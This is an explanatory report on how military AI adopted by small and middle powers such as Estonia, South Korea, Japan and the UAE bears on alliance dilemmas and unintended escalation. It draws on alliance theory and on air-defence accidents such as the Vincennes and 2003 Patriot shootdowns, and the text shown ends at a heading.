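# How military AI in small and middle powers affects alliances and the risk of escalation

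## What do small and middle powers want from allies, and what can go wrong?

A military alliance is a formal agreement between states about when they will use or refrain from using force for one another's sake. The most familiar kind is the defence pact, whose members promise to help any member that suffers an armed attack. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is one, and the United States has separate pacts with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. A defence pact is usually its weaker members' main protection against a stronger neighbour.

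Many of these weaker members are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their armed forces, using trained software to sort radar tracks and camera images, recommend targets or guide drones. Better sensors and cheaper weapons could let them rely less on their allies. They could also tempt a government to take risks whose consequences fall on its allies, and a machine that fires within seconds could start a fight before any government has decided to. Judging these claims requires some alliance theory, most of which predates these systems and comes from studies of 1914, the 1930s and the Cold War.

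### Small states, middle powers and patrons

Here, a small state is one that cannot defend itself alone against its likely attackers and so depends on others. A middle power has substantial forces and regional influence but still relies on a stronger state or an alliance against its main threats. A patron is the stronger ally that guarantees a weaker one's security, most often the United States. Estonia is clearly a small state and Australia a middle power, but many countries fall between the two.

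Scholars have never agreed on what makes a state small. The easiest test is population, and Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, report that most academic definitions put the ceiling at 10 or 15 million people, though some go as high as 30 million. By that test Israel is a small state, even though it has one of the strongest air forces in its region. Robert Rothstein argued in his 1968 book on alliances and small powers that ranking states by people, soldiers or money reveals little about the problems a particular state faces. Robert Keohane's review article *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) also shifted attention from population to a state's influence on the international system.

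Wivel, Bailes and Archer (2014), in *Setting the scene*, extend Rothstein's objection. They argue that a world ranking misses the threats small states face, which mostly come from their own neighbourhood, and that any cut-off is arbitrary, such as one that makes a state of 20 million people a great power and one of 18 million a small power. Adding a tier of middle powers, they argue, only makes the problem worse. They instead call a state small when it is the weaker party in an unequal relationship that it cannot change on its own. By this definition, Romania is small in relation to Russia and great in relation to Moldova. Within NATO, a US departure would immediately change every member's security, while a Danish departure would mostly affect Denmark.

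The definitions above lean towards this relational view, since they are based on who is likely to attack a state and how dependent it is. This makes "middle power" a rough label, and a weapon could in principle change a state's category if it let that state hold off its likely attacker alone.

### What a small state gets, and what it pays

A small state can field fewer troops than a large one, spend less on military research and sustain a campaign for less time. It often has little territory to retreat into. Some small states stay neutral, which has worked best behind natural barriers such as the Swiss mountains. Others side with the power that threatens them (bandwagoning) or join weaker states against it (balancing). Stephen Walt expected the weakest states to bandwagon because they add so little to any opposing coalition, but Eric Labs found that they bandwagon about as rarely as great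 powers do.

Besides extra soldiers, an alliance gives a small state access to technology and intelligence that it could hardly develop alone, although the patron decides how much to share. Thorhallsson and Steinsson recount that early in the Cold War, the United States kept its intelligence from Iceland because it thought Iceland could not store it safely.

Much of shelter theory also comes from Iceland. In *Alliance theory and alliance 'shelter'*, Bailes, Thayer and Thorhallsson (2016) criticised ordinary alliance theory for treating small states as weaker great powers. In *The Theory of Shelter*, Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018) proposed instead that small states look to larger states and international organisations for political shelter (military and diplomatic backing), economic shelter (loans, market access, a shared currency) and societal shelter (a flow of people and ideas). They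 want shelter before a crisis to make one less likely, during it to be sure of help, and afterwards to recover. In return, the provider may set conditions, and the small state loses some freedom to choose its own policy.

Shelter theory provides a useful list of what small states want, but it is weaker as an explanation. Thorhallsson and Steinsson count a relationship as shelter only if the small state gains more from it than it loses, so a relationship that becomes a net loss no longer counts as shelter and can't be evidence against the theory. *Small states shelter diplomacy*, a later article that tries to connect the theory with alliance bargaining, calls it promising but underdeveloped and short of empirical tests.

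Military shelter depends on a promise, and such promises leave allies room to decide how much help to give. Article 5 of the NATO treaty, for example, commits each member to assist an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary". Governments keep these promises in most cases, according to research reviewed by Thorhallsson and Steinsson, but small states remember the exceptions. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin 2026), an article on the ethics of breaking a defence pact, lists France's failure to help Russia against Japan in 1904–05 and, more debatably, the failure of the Rio Pact, a treaty among states of the Americas, to help Argentina in 1982. It also notes that Donald Trump's return to the US presidency in 2025 has greatly increased European fears of another such failure.

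### Snyder's alliance security dilemma

The standard account of those fears comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder 1984) examines how states that have already formed an alliance decide how firmly to commit themselves, and how far to back one another in a particular quarrel with an adversary. Two fears push these decisions in opposite directions. One is abandonment, in which an ally fails to give the support that its partner expected. The other is entrapment, in which an ally's quarrel draws a state into a conflict over interests that it does not share, or shares only in part.

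A government that worries about abandonment may move closer to its ally by declaring its support in public, sending troops or dropping the conditions it had attached to its help. The ally then has less reason to doubt the government or look for another partner, so the risk of abandonment falls. But the risk of entrapment rises, because the ally can take a harder line with its adversary now that it expects help if the quarrel turns into a war.

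Moving away from an ally has the opposite effects. A government that attaches conditions to its help, or criticises its ally's policy, gives that ally reason to be careful. But the ally may also doubt that help will come, and may make other arrangements or decline to help when the first government is in trouble.

UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that critics accused Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, of risking the American alliance by keeping his distance from Washington on defence spending and China. The article argues that closer ties also carry risks, since they could take Australia into conflicts that do not serve its interests.

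Rubin states that as the risk of entrapment falls, the risk of abandonment rises, and vice versa. This holds for each step a state takes towards or away from an ally, but a state can still have much to fear from both. In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) show how this applied to a weaker ally, South Korea, during the nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. Seoul could lose American protection, and it could also be drawn into a war that Washington had started. Older work mostly assumed that strong allies worry about entrapment and weak ones about abandonment.

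An ally's room to maneuver depends on how badly each side needs the other. Snyder separates direct dependence, the need for an ally's military help, from indirect dependence, an interest in keeping the ally out of the adversary's hands. During the Cold War, NATO's European members depended directly and heavily on the United States, which depended on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power. Snyder therefore judged the dilemma milder in a world of two superpowers than in the Europe of 1914, where allies were more nearly equal and could change sides. Before 1914, France offered Russia a stronger commitment because it needed Russia more than Russia needed France, and it extracted a stronger commitment from Britain, which needed France more than France needed Britain.

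### The second game, against the adversary

An alliance exists because of an adversary, and the adversary watches what the allies do. Snyder treats dealing with the adversary as a second game, which a state plays alongside the one with its allies. The state can stand firm or conciliate. Firmness deters an opponent looking for easy gains but can provoke one who is mainly afraid, while conciliation calms a fearful opponent but may embolden a greedy one. The state cannot be certain which kind it faces.

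A move in one of the two games is also a move in the other. Supporting an ally usually means standing firm against its adversary, and holding back from the ally looks conciliatory to the adversary. A patron's choice therefore has four possible effects, two good and two bad.

| Patron's choice | Effect on the ally | Effect on the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Firm support | Reassures it, but may encourage it to take risks | Deters it, or provokes it |
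| Weak or vague support | Restrains it, but may drive it away | Calms it, or emboldens it |

Snyder summarizes the patron's task as restraining the ally without alienating it and deterring the opponent without provoking it. Mixed signals might achieve all of that, but they might also fail more badly than a clear policy would, because each side can overhear what the patron tells the other.

Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, found this treatment insightful but imprecise and combined the two games into one. The players are a Challenger, a Defender (the patron), and the Defender's weaker ally, the Protégé. The Challenger either does nothing or makes a demand, and the Protégé gives in or holds firm. If the Protégé holds firm, the Defender must either support it or refuse. If the Defender supports it, the Challenger backs down or fights.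 If the Defender refuses, the Protégé has to yield, and then either stays with the Defender or leaves for another partner.

In their illustrative numbers, the Defender values a war at its ally's side at 1, an ally that loses but stays at 2, and an ally that leaves at 0. If the Defender is sure that the Challenger will fight, support yields 1 and refusal yields an average of 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the ally leaves after a refusal. Support is therefore better only if *p* is greater than one half.

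The full model, in which the players are unsure of one another's preferences, supports the same conclusion. An unequivocal commitment is the Defender's best choice only when the ally's threat to leave is highly credible. Otherwise the Defender does best to "straddle", supporting the ally with some probability and leaving both other players uncertain. This sometimes deters the Challenger and restrains the ally. It always fails against a Challenger that would rather fight than back down, and it can fail even against a hesitant one. These results assume that the Defender cares little about the issue in dispute but would rather fight than lose its ally. Austria-Hungary may well have mattered that much to Germany in 1914. The government of a small ally on NATO's edge may not know whether it matters that much to Washington.

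Zagare and Kilgour built the model to explain British policy in 1914. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would neither bind Britain to fight for France nor promise Germany to stay out. The policy failed, and historians still disagree about whether a clear statement either way would have prevented the war. American policy on Taiwan is similarly ambiguous. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 leaves vague when the United States would fight, to both deter Beijing and restrain Taipei.

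### Chain gangs, passed bucks and free riders

Snyder's dilemma does not predict which way allies will err. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), the latter a different scholar, proposed an answer for systems of several great powers. In chain-ganging, states tie themselves so tightly to their allies that one reckless member pulls the rest into war, because they cannot let it be destroyed. Their example is 1914, when Germany could not let Austria-Hungary fall and Russia could not let France fall. In buck-passing, each state avoids confronting a threat in the hope that another will do so, as Britain and France did while Hitler rearmed.

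On their account, the two cases differed because leaders held different beliefs about weapons. Before 1914, leaders wrongly thought that attack had the advantage, so they believed an ally might collapse in weeks and everyone had to march at once. In the 1930s, they wrongly thought that defence had the advantage, so it seemed safe to let an ally hold out alone for a while.

Christensen and Snyder's theory suggests that AI will encourage chain-ganging if it leads governments to believe that whoever strikes first will win, and buck-passing if it leads them to believe that a small state can hold its own border with few resources. But their argument concerns great powers of similar strength. A superpower can survive the loss of a small ally, so if it is drawn into that ally's war, it must be for another reason, such as protecting its reputation. Their main case is also disputed. *Does Chain-Ganging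 Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) draws on newer histories of 1914 to argue that chain-ganging did not cause that war. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, report that scholars have identified no war into which an emboldened ally entrapped the United States.

Free-riding means contributing less to the common defence because others will provide it anyway. It can go on for decades in peacetime budgets, and economists have a model of burden-sharing to explain it. Buck-passing, by contrast, concerns who will confront a particular threat.

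### Escalation that someone wants, and escalation that nobody does

Allies can also end up in a war, or in a larger one, without anyone dragging them into it. A conflict escalates when it intensifies or spreads to new places or domains, such as space. *Back to the Brink*, from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, calls the first vertical escalation and the second horizontal escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND book for the US Air Force summarised in Small Wars Journal (2008), sorts escalation by its mechanism into deliberate, accidental and inadvertent.

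Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation all occurred within a few weeks in the Korean War. In October 1950 the United States deliberately widened the war by sending its troops north across the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, to take the whole country. The same month, two American jets lost their way and strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok. This was an accident, since nobody had ordered an attack on the Soviet Union, and Moscow protested without striking back. The American advance towards the Chinese border also brought China's army into the war. That escalation was inadvertent because American leaders had chosen to advance but had thought Chinese intervention unlikely.

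Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) is the best-known account of the idea. It considers a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Ordinary operations, such as hunting submarines or destroying air defences, could have endangered Soviet nuclear forces and pushed Moscow towards using them, even if no NATO commander intended that.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter a deliberate attacker, but they do nothing to stop a pilot from getting lost, and they may make an inadvertent spiral worse if the opponent is frightened, as in Snyder's second game. Real crises also mix these kinds of escalation. For example, an accident may start a crisis and a deliberate reply may prolong it.

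### Alliance stability

Here alliance stability means that members keep their commitments, trust one another's conduct and do not end up in wars they did not choose. People often judge stability by how long an alliance lasts, but an alliance can last for decades while its members doubt one another. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites averages of more than 40 years for US alliances since the Second World War and less than 10 years for alliances among other states between 1815 and 1944. Alliance stability is also separate from crisis stability, the degree to which a crisis gives neither side a strong reason to strike first, because even a loyal alliance can face an adversary that thinks it must strike first.

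Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, name alliance entrapment as one way a smaller war could grow into a war between great powers, and they think AI is somewhat likely to raise that danger. This is a qualitative judgement, so the mechanisms still need to be checked one at a time. Three questions cover most of them, and each requires separating what the AI does from what people do, including steering drones by hand. Does AI make it more likely that one ally entraps another, or that a patron who fears entrapment abandons its ally? Does it let small and middle powers free-ride on the defence that others provide? Does it make fights more likely to start or spread without any government intending it?

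## Which AI-enabled defence systems do these states field, and how much do the machines decide?

"AI" can mean a program that sorts camera images or a missile that picks its own target, so this report's questions about it have no single answer. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) ask researchers and officials to name the specific system instead where they can, because an objection to one kind of military software often does not apply to another.

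Here, an AI-enabled defence system is a military system in which trained software detects, classifies, recommends or acts. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a function, such as choosing a target, without a person deciding each time. A system can have either AI or autonomy without the other. The Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that Japanese destroyers carry against incoming missiles, can find, track and fire at a target by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. It follows fixed rules instead of learning from data, and navies have used it since the 1980s. An image classifier on a border camera uses machine learning but has no weapon to fire.

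### What the software does

The last column of the table shows how far each example has got, since governments announce much more than they field.

| Function | What the software does | Where a person decides | Example and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and sensor fusion | Labels objects in camera, radar or radio data and merges the reports into one picture | Someone decides how to respond to each report | Estonia's KOLT battle-management system; AI additions under consideration |
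| Decision support | Ranks targets, proposes weapons or drafts options | A commander accepts, changes or rejects the proposal | Japan's system for its Joint Operations Command; in a budget request |
| Jamming | Detects a drone's signals and helps choose which to block | An operator switches the jammer on, or sets the conditions in which it starts | Emirati jammers; in service |
| Interceptor drones | Can steer the drone in its last seconds | A pilot or crew picks the target and launches | Japan's 3D-printed interceptors; on order |
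| Gun and missile air defence | Turns radar echoes into tracks, ranks them and aims | The crew approves each shot, or allows automatic fire and can stop it | Japan's destroyers and Patriot batteries; in service |
| Border sentries | Picks out a person near a fence and raises an alarm | A soldier checks the alarm and decides what to do | South Korea's frontline cameras; in service |
| Uncrewed boats and aircraft | Holds a course and, in some models, recognises a target | An operator steers, or chooses the target or area before launch | Japan's SHIELD; planned for fiscal 2027 |

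Most autonomous functions in service cover a single task, within limits that people set beforehand. For example, software that distinguishes soldiers from wild boar cannot identify whether a soldier is attacking or defecting.

Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. Militaries have used them since the 1970s. The early ones relied on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones learn from examples, so they can find tanks in drone video or extract intelligence from intercepted messages. Companies market them heavily. Palantir, the American firm whose Maven software NATO bought in 2025, advertises a product that merges satellite, radar and social-media data and answers questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often seem to echo the firm's marketing. Even when a tool works as advertised, the commander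 chooses from what it displays, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

### One engagement, from radar return to launch

If a propeller-driven attack drone flies towards a coastal radar station at 180 kilometres an hour and the radar first detects it 30 kilometres away, the crew has ten minutes before it arrives. Software discards the echoes from waves and birds and joins the rest into a track with a speed, height and heading. A classifier compares the track with known types and labels it an attack drone, with 90 per cent confidence. Another program ranks it by threat against the other tracks and proposes a weapon.

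If a person is in the loop, the operator sees the track, the label and the proposed weapon, and must approve the launch. If a person is on the loop, the crew authorises the system in advance to fire at anything it labels an attack drone inside a marked zone, and the system launches unless the operator stops it. The two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing, because the drone gets through in the first case and the interceptor launches in the second, even if the label was wrong. Which arrangement a crew may use depends on its rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against what forces may fire.

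Speed pushes crews towards the second arrangement. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cover the same 30 kilometres in two minutes, and a salvo would leave crews only seconds to decide on each missile. The computer scientist Tanel Tammet warns in Trialoog, a Tallinn University of Technology publication, that a person can keep a formal role in the decision while events move too fast for them to step in.

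Official promises of human control can be vague about how much the machine decides. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025) requires a human to make the final decision to use lethal force, but states that "kill switch solutions, presets, or other solutions" can ensure this. A kill switch lets a person supervise the system and stop it, whereas a preset moves the decision to some time before the engagement, when nobody knows exactly what will fly into the zone.

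In Japan's plan for stopping a ballistic missile, the commander of the Joint Operations Command, a Japanese officer, allocates the interceptors, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2025). Japan relies on an American early-warning satellite to detect the launch. Japanese destroyers and ground radars then track the missile, and a command network merges their reports. Once the commander has allocated the interceptors, destroyers or Patriot batteries fire them.

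### Why governments want these systems

Many of these governments are short of soldiers. South Korea's low birth rate has shrunk its pool of conscripts. Its defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said in April 2026 that it was physically impossible to keep hundreds of thousands of troops along the border fence, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Japan's defence ministry also cites population decline as a reason to build up uncrewed forces urgently. Long frontiers make the shortage worse. Japan's territory stretches over 3,000 kilometres, much of it small islands, and South Korea has to watch a land border of about 250 kilometres day and night.

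Another reason is the price of air defence. An Iranian-designed Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor several million, so a defender who fires a Patriot at every drone may run out of missiles or money before the attacker does. Japan wants cheap uncrewed weapons partly to make its air defence more cost-efficient (Yamaguchi 2026, *Japan doubled defense spending to counter China*). The savings come mainly from using a cheaper interceptor, but AI can add to them if it lets one crew handle more targets or guides a cheap drone through the last few seconds of its flight.

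Governments also hope to build an industry. Estonia wants its defence sector to grow from €730 million in 2025 to €2 billion by 2030 and, because its home market is small, is looking for partners as far away as Singapore, according to Shephard's *Estonia builds Asia-Pacific links as it looks to scale defence industry capabilities*.

Estonia also develops military AI for the sake of its alliance. Its Ministry of Defence calls this "to an extent, an obligation", because Estonian forces must be able to work with the allies that help to protect the country. The ministry warns that cooperation with NATO will otherwise suffer, which would harm Estonia's security. In Snyder's terms, Estonia is moving closer to its allies to make abandonment less likely.

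### Can commercial AI help smaller powers catch up?

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which had many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. Because private companies drive much of AI's development, he thought its military uses might spread quickly, leaving the first countries to adopt them with only a brief lead. But if armed forces find it hard to build on commercial products, he thought the United States and China could keep their advantage.

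Which AI-enabled systems a state fields, and how much it lets them decide, depend on how much of a working military system it can buy ready-made. A government can license a general image-recognition model, but it also needs pictures of the enemy's vehicles to train the model on, networks to carry the results, staff who can test it, and a procurement office that can buy it before it goes out of date. Training data may be the hardest of these to get in peacetime. Ukraine had collected about two million hours of battlefield drone video by late 2024, according to a Reuters figure cited in the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026).

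Estonia is a favourable test of Horowitz's case because, although it has only about 1.4 million people, its public services are all online and its companies have long worked on AI and uncrewed vehicles. In March 2025 the defence ministry published its first defence AI strategy, which aims to speed up decisions and targeting, improve logistics and strengthen local industry. The ministry promised to spend 30 to 50 per cent of the annual research and development budget on defence AI under its 2026–2035 plan.

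Estonia's defence ministry said that AI expertise across its institutions was low, with only a few people having the relevant education and experience, and that Estonian schools and universities did not train enough technology specialists. The armed forces still had to plan and build the digital infrastructure on which AI would run, and would consider appointing a chief innovation officer. The ministry gave priority to ammunition, allocating it €1.55 billion of its €5.3 billion budget for 2025–2028, because conventional weapons, especially artillery, were still causing much of the loss in Ukraine.

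Huismans, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Small State, Digital Giant*, a RAND Europe study commissioned by Microsoft. They report that some analysts consider the Estonian military inherently sceptical of new technology, and that such a small force has little room for error when it makes a major change. Their source is a 2023 analysis that predates the strategy. The French research institute IRIS (2026) identifies procurement as a further obstacle. Estonian law lets the government describe a problem and invite solutions instead of prescribing technical specifications, but officials do not yet use this method widely. Spending is not the main constraint, since Estonia has committed to raise its defence budget from 3.43 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 5 per cent from 2026.

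Estonia has done better in niches. Its best-known product is Milrem Robotics' ground robot THeMIS, which 18 countries were using or trying out when Huismans and colleagues wrote. That makes Estonia a leader in uncrewed ground vehicles, though sales don't show how much the robot does without an operator. Estonian firms also test their products in Ukraine, which partly makes up for the lack of wartime experience at home. One firm, DefSecIntel, has a centre there where soldiers can tell its engineers directly what to change. Other products have so far only been promised. Frankenburg Technologies claims that its anti-drone missiles will find their targets autonomously, and Meridein Group plans a factory that could make 2,000 drones a day.

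To gain expertise it lacks, Estonia's Force Transformation Command also signed an agreement with the Finnish military's AI centre to share knowledge, training and development work, although Nordic Defence Sector reports that neither side committed any money. Estonia's record so far partly supports Horowitz's argument. Commercial skills have let a very small state compete in a few products, but its armed forces have adopted AI more slowly than its companies have sold it.

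### South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates

In South Korea, AI software at frontline units such as the 22nd Infantry Division analyses surveillance footage along the coast and the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two Koreas, and replaces or assists human sentries, according to Choi (2026). Its tasks include telling people from wildlife, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*. The country's arms procurement agency says that new thermal cameras, which it finished installing in December 2024, have reduced problems with false alarms. But the agency is judging its own purchase, and Janes, a defence publisher, notes that the agency had earlier declined to give more information.

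The government plans to cut the troops at guard posts near the zone from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. The software would then matter more, because fewer soldiers could check its alarms or notice what it missed. Plans for robots in maintenance, logistics and medical units are at a much earlier stage. In April 2026 the army was still choosing an institute to study them, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (2026).

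Japan's main project is SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a coastal defence that relies on large numbers of cheap uncrewed vehicles. The government has budgeted ¥100.1 billion for it in fiscal 2026 and aims to establish it in fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027. The defence ministry's earlier request, for ¥128.7 billion, listed ten types of vehicle. Most are aerial drones for attacking ships or vehicles, and one defends radar sites. The others include an uncrewed boat that strikes ships and an underwater vehicle that gathers intelligence about them. The ministry requested another ¥2.3 billion just to demonstrate that it could control different types at once. So far SHIELD is mostly an order for vehicles, and the software to make them work together has yet to be proven.

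Japan is also buying interceptor drones and expects to install them near radar sites, bases and ships by 2027 (Chavez, 2026, *Japan joins the global craze to field interceptor drones*). In August 2026 its procurement agency signed a mass-production agreement for 3D-printed models. Making drones entirely in Japan will be harder, because Chinese imports dominate the country's commercial drone market.

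Japan's plans for command software go further. The defence ministry has described a future in which AI recommends the best way and time to use force. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes a system that would help the Joint Operations Command select targets, P and Sankar report in *Japan's FY 2027 defence budget request targets AI, unmanned, stand-off capabilities*. It also includes an "AI orchestrator" that would choose among several AI systems and run them autonomously. Officials told Yamaguchi that Japan might use American AI, develop its own or combine the two, so the software could reduce or increase Japan's dependence on the United States.

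The United Arab Emirates has concentrated its efforts in EDGE, a state-owned arms group. In Breaking Defense's *EDGE CEO talks company's role in Iran conflict, plus future partnerships*, chief executive Hamad Al Marar named two EDGE systems that Emirati forces used against Iranian drones in 2026. SKYSHIELD jams radio links and satellite navigation, while NAVCONTROL jams navigation signals or imitates them to mislead a drone about its position. Neither technique requires AI. Skyknight, EDGE's interceptor missile, was not yet in service. Al Marar spoke of AI mainly as a help in designing equipment and planning missions. He put more weight on control, saying the Emirates could reprogram and modify their own defences during the war, whereas an imported system would have taken weeks to arrive.

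## How could automated surveillance or air defence cause a fight that nobody intended?

An air defence battery can start a fight that nobody wants if a single mistake goes uncorrected through six steps. A sensor detects an object, software classifies it, a program or an officer recommends an action, and the battery fires. The other side then decides what the shot meant and responds. Someone could catch the mistake at any step, and automation makes that easier at some steps and harder at others.

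### From a radar echo to a reprisal

Suppose a transport plane from a large country strays over a smaller neighbour's coast at night. The smaller country is more likely to notice if it has better sensors. It bought them for that reason, but its government now also faces incidents it would once have known nothing about.

Software then has to identify the object. A classifier does worst on things unlike its training examples, and a small state at peace has few recordings of real attacks to train it on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and of a border system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The paper adds that such failures are hard to spot because users often cannot tell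 what the model based its answer on.

An air defence computer's recommendation can hide how uncertain it is. In a Patriot battery, the computer's conclusions appear as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A missile icon can look the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak, so operators may trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias that experimenters have tried to measure.

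A crew that only supervises an automatic air defence system may have just seconds to stop a mistaken launch. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and reported that several short-range ones need about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. That gives an operator barely enough time to read the screen, and too little to call an airport to check whether the target is a civilian aircraft.

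The neighbour's government now has to work out why its crew was killed. It cannot tell whether an officer chose to fire, a program fired by itself or the software failed. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, asks what should happen if a state blames an attack on a flawed algorithm, and finds that law and military doctrine offer almost no guidance. Blaming the algorithm may be honest, but a state that had fired on purpose would do the same.

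The last step is the neighbour's response. A cabinet usually takes hours or days to decide on a reprisal, which leaves time for an apology or an investigation. That protection weakens if the neighbour has set its forces to react automatically.

### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many harmless objects are in the sky. Suppose a coastal radar network tracks 10,000 objects in a quiet month, of which 10 are hostile. If its classifier is right 99 per cent of the time for both hostile and harmless objects, it will flag nearly all of the 10 hostile objects, but also about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About 91 per cent of its alarms will therefore be false.

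If the same classifier is used during a raid in which 800 of 1,000 tracked objects are hostile, almost every alarm is correct, but the software still flags about two friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile.

| | Quiet month | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Objects tracked | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile objects | 10 | 800 |
| Hostile objects flagged | 9.9 | 792 |
| Harmless objects flagged | 99.9 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 91% | 0.25% |

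The share of alarms that are real is *sh* / (*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*)), where *h* is the share of objects that are hostile, *s* is the chance that the classifier flags a hostile object, and *f* is the chance that it flags a harmless one. In the quiet month *h* is one in a thousand, so even a small *f* can make most alarms false. Cutting *f* from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would still leave half the alarms false.

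Automatic fire may be tolerable in the raid, since waiting for approval could let missiles through. With the same setting in the quiet month, the system would shoot at 100 harmless objects. Requiring a person to approve each shot helps a great deal, but an operator who caught 99 of every 100 false alarms would still allow one shot at a harmless object each month. Real crews also check flight plans, transponder signals and courses, which clear most harmless traffic before anyone considers firing.

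The danger is greatest between peace and war, when a government that expects a raid has loosened its rules of engagement but airliners are still flying. In May 1987 the captain of the American frigate USS Stark, in the Persian Gulf, held his fire while his ship tracked an Iraqi jet for an hour. The jet then hit the Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US Navy gave its captains in the Gulf much more freedom to shoot, and 14 months after the attack one of them shot down an airliner.

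### Three accidents on alert

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. They sent warnings, got no answer and fired four minutes after the plane first appeared on radar. All 290 people on board died.

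The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and ships and can control the weapons against them. Its screens showed the plane climbing, but people in the control room reported that it was descending. Aegis may have contributed to this error. It had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, to match the one used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. The old number then passed to an American A-6 that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up 4474 would have found a descending aircraft. The Sides did not have Aegis but had the same radar data, and its captain decided that the plane was not behaving like a fighter.

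Scholars still disagree about whether Aegis identified the plane as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how people treat advice from algorithms, states that it did and that the stressed crew rejected the identification. On that account, the crew trusted the machine too little. But the Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgment. The Pentagon's version is more credible on this point because its investigators examined the system itself. Aegis reported the altitude correctly and handled the track number in a confusing way, but it did not assess whether the plane was civilian.

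Automation played a larger part in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017) worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. In *Patriot Wars*, he explains that the system's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but dropped that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had needed the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles.

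After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check before a missile was fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that crews prepare. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile destroyed the F-18. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the order would cause a launch.

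The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, an even worse ratio than in the quiet month above. If the batteries had misread only one flight in 10,000, they would have misread four. The coded signals that identify friendly aircraft also worked very badly, and a battery could have almost no contact with anyone who might have corrected it. Training made matters worse, because Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else, according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). By the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count, the two aircraft made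 up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war. The subject is current again because American jets were lost over Kuwait in 2026.

In a third incident in 2003, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot, believing that the battery was an enemy one, bombed the radar (Fox News, *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*). A false classification on the ground had led one American unit to attack another.

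The most recent of the three accidents happened on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian air defences were on high alert for a counter-attack, but Tehran's airport stayed open. A Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Early press coverage focused on the Tor's automatic mode, in which it can target anything it does not recognise as friendly and launch within about eight seconds. Iran's investigators later reported mainly human errors. The crew had not realigned the radar after moving the battery, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction, and the operator fired without permission after failing to reach his command post, according to their report. Better classification software would not have corrected the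 radar's alignment, because it would have used the same false bearing.

These systems all followed rules that engineers had written, and none learned from data. The accidents are therefore evidence about automation and crews on alert, and only indirectly about AI.

### Why the accidents did not spread

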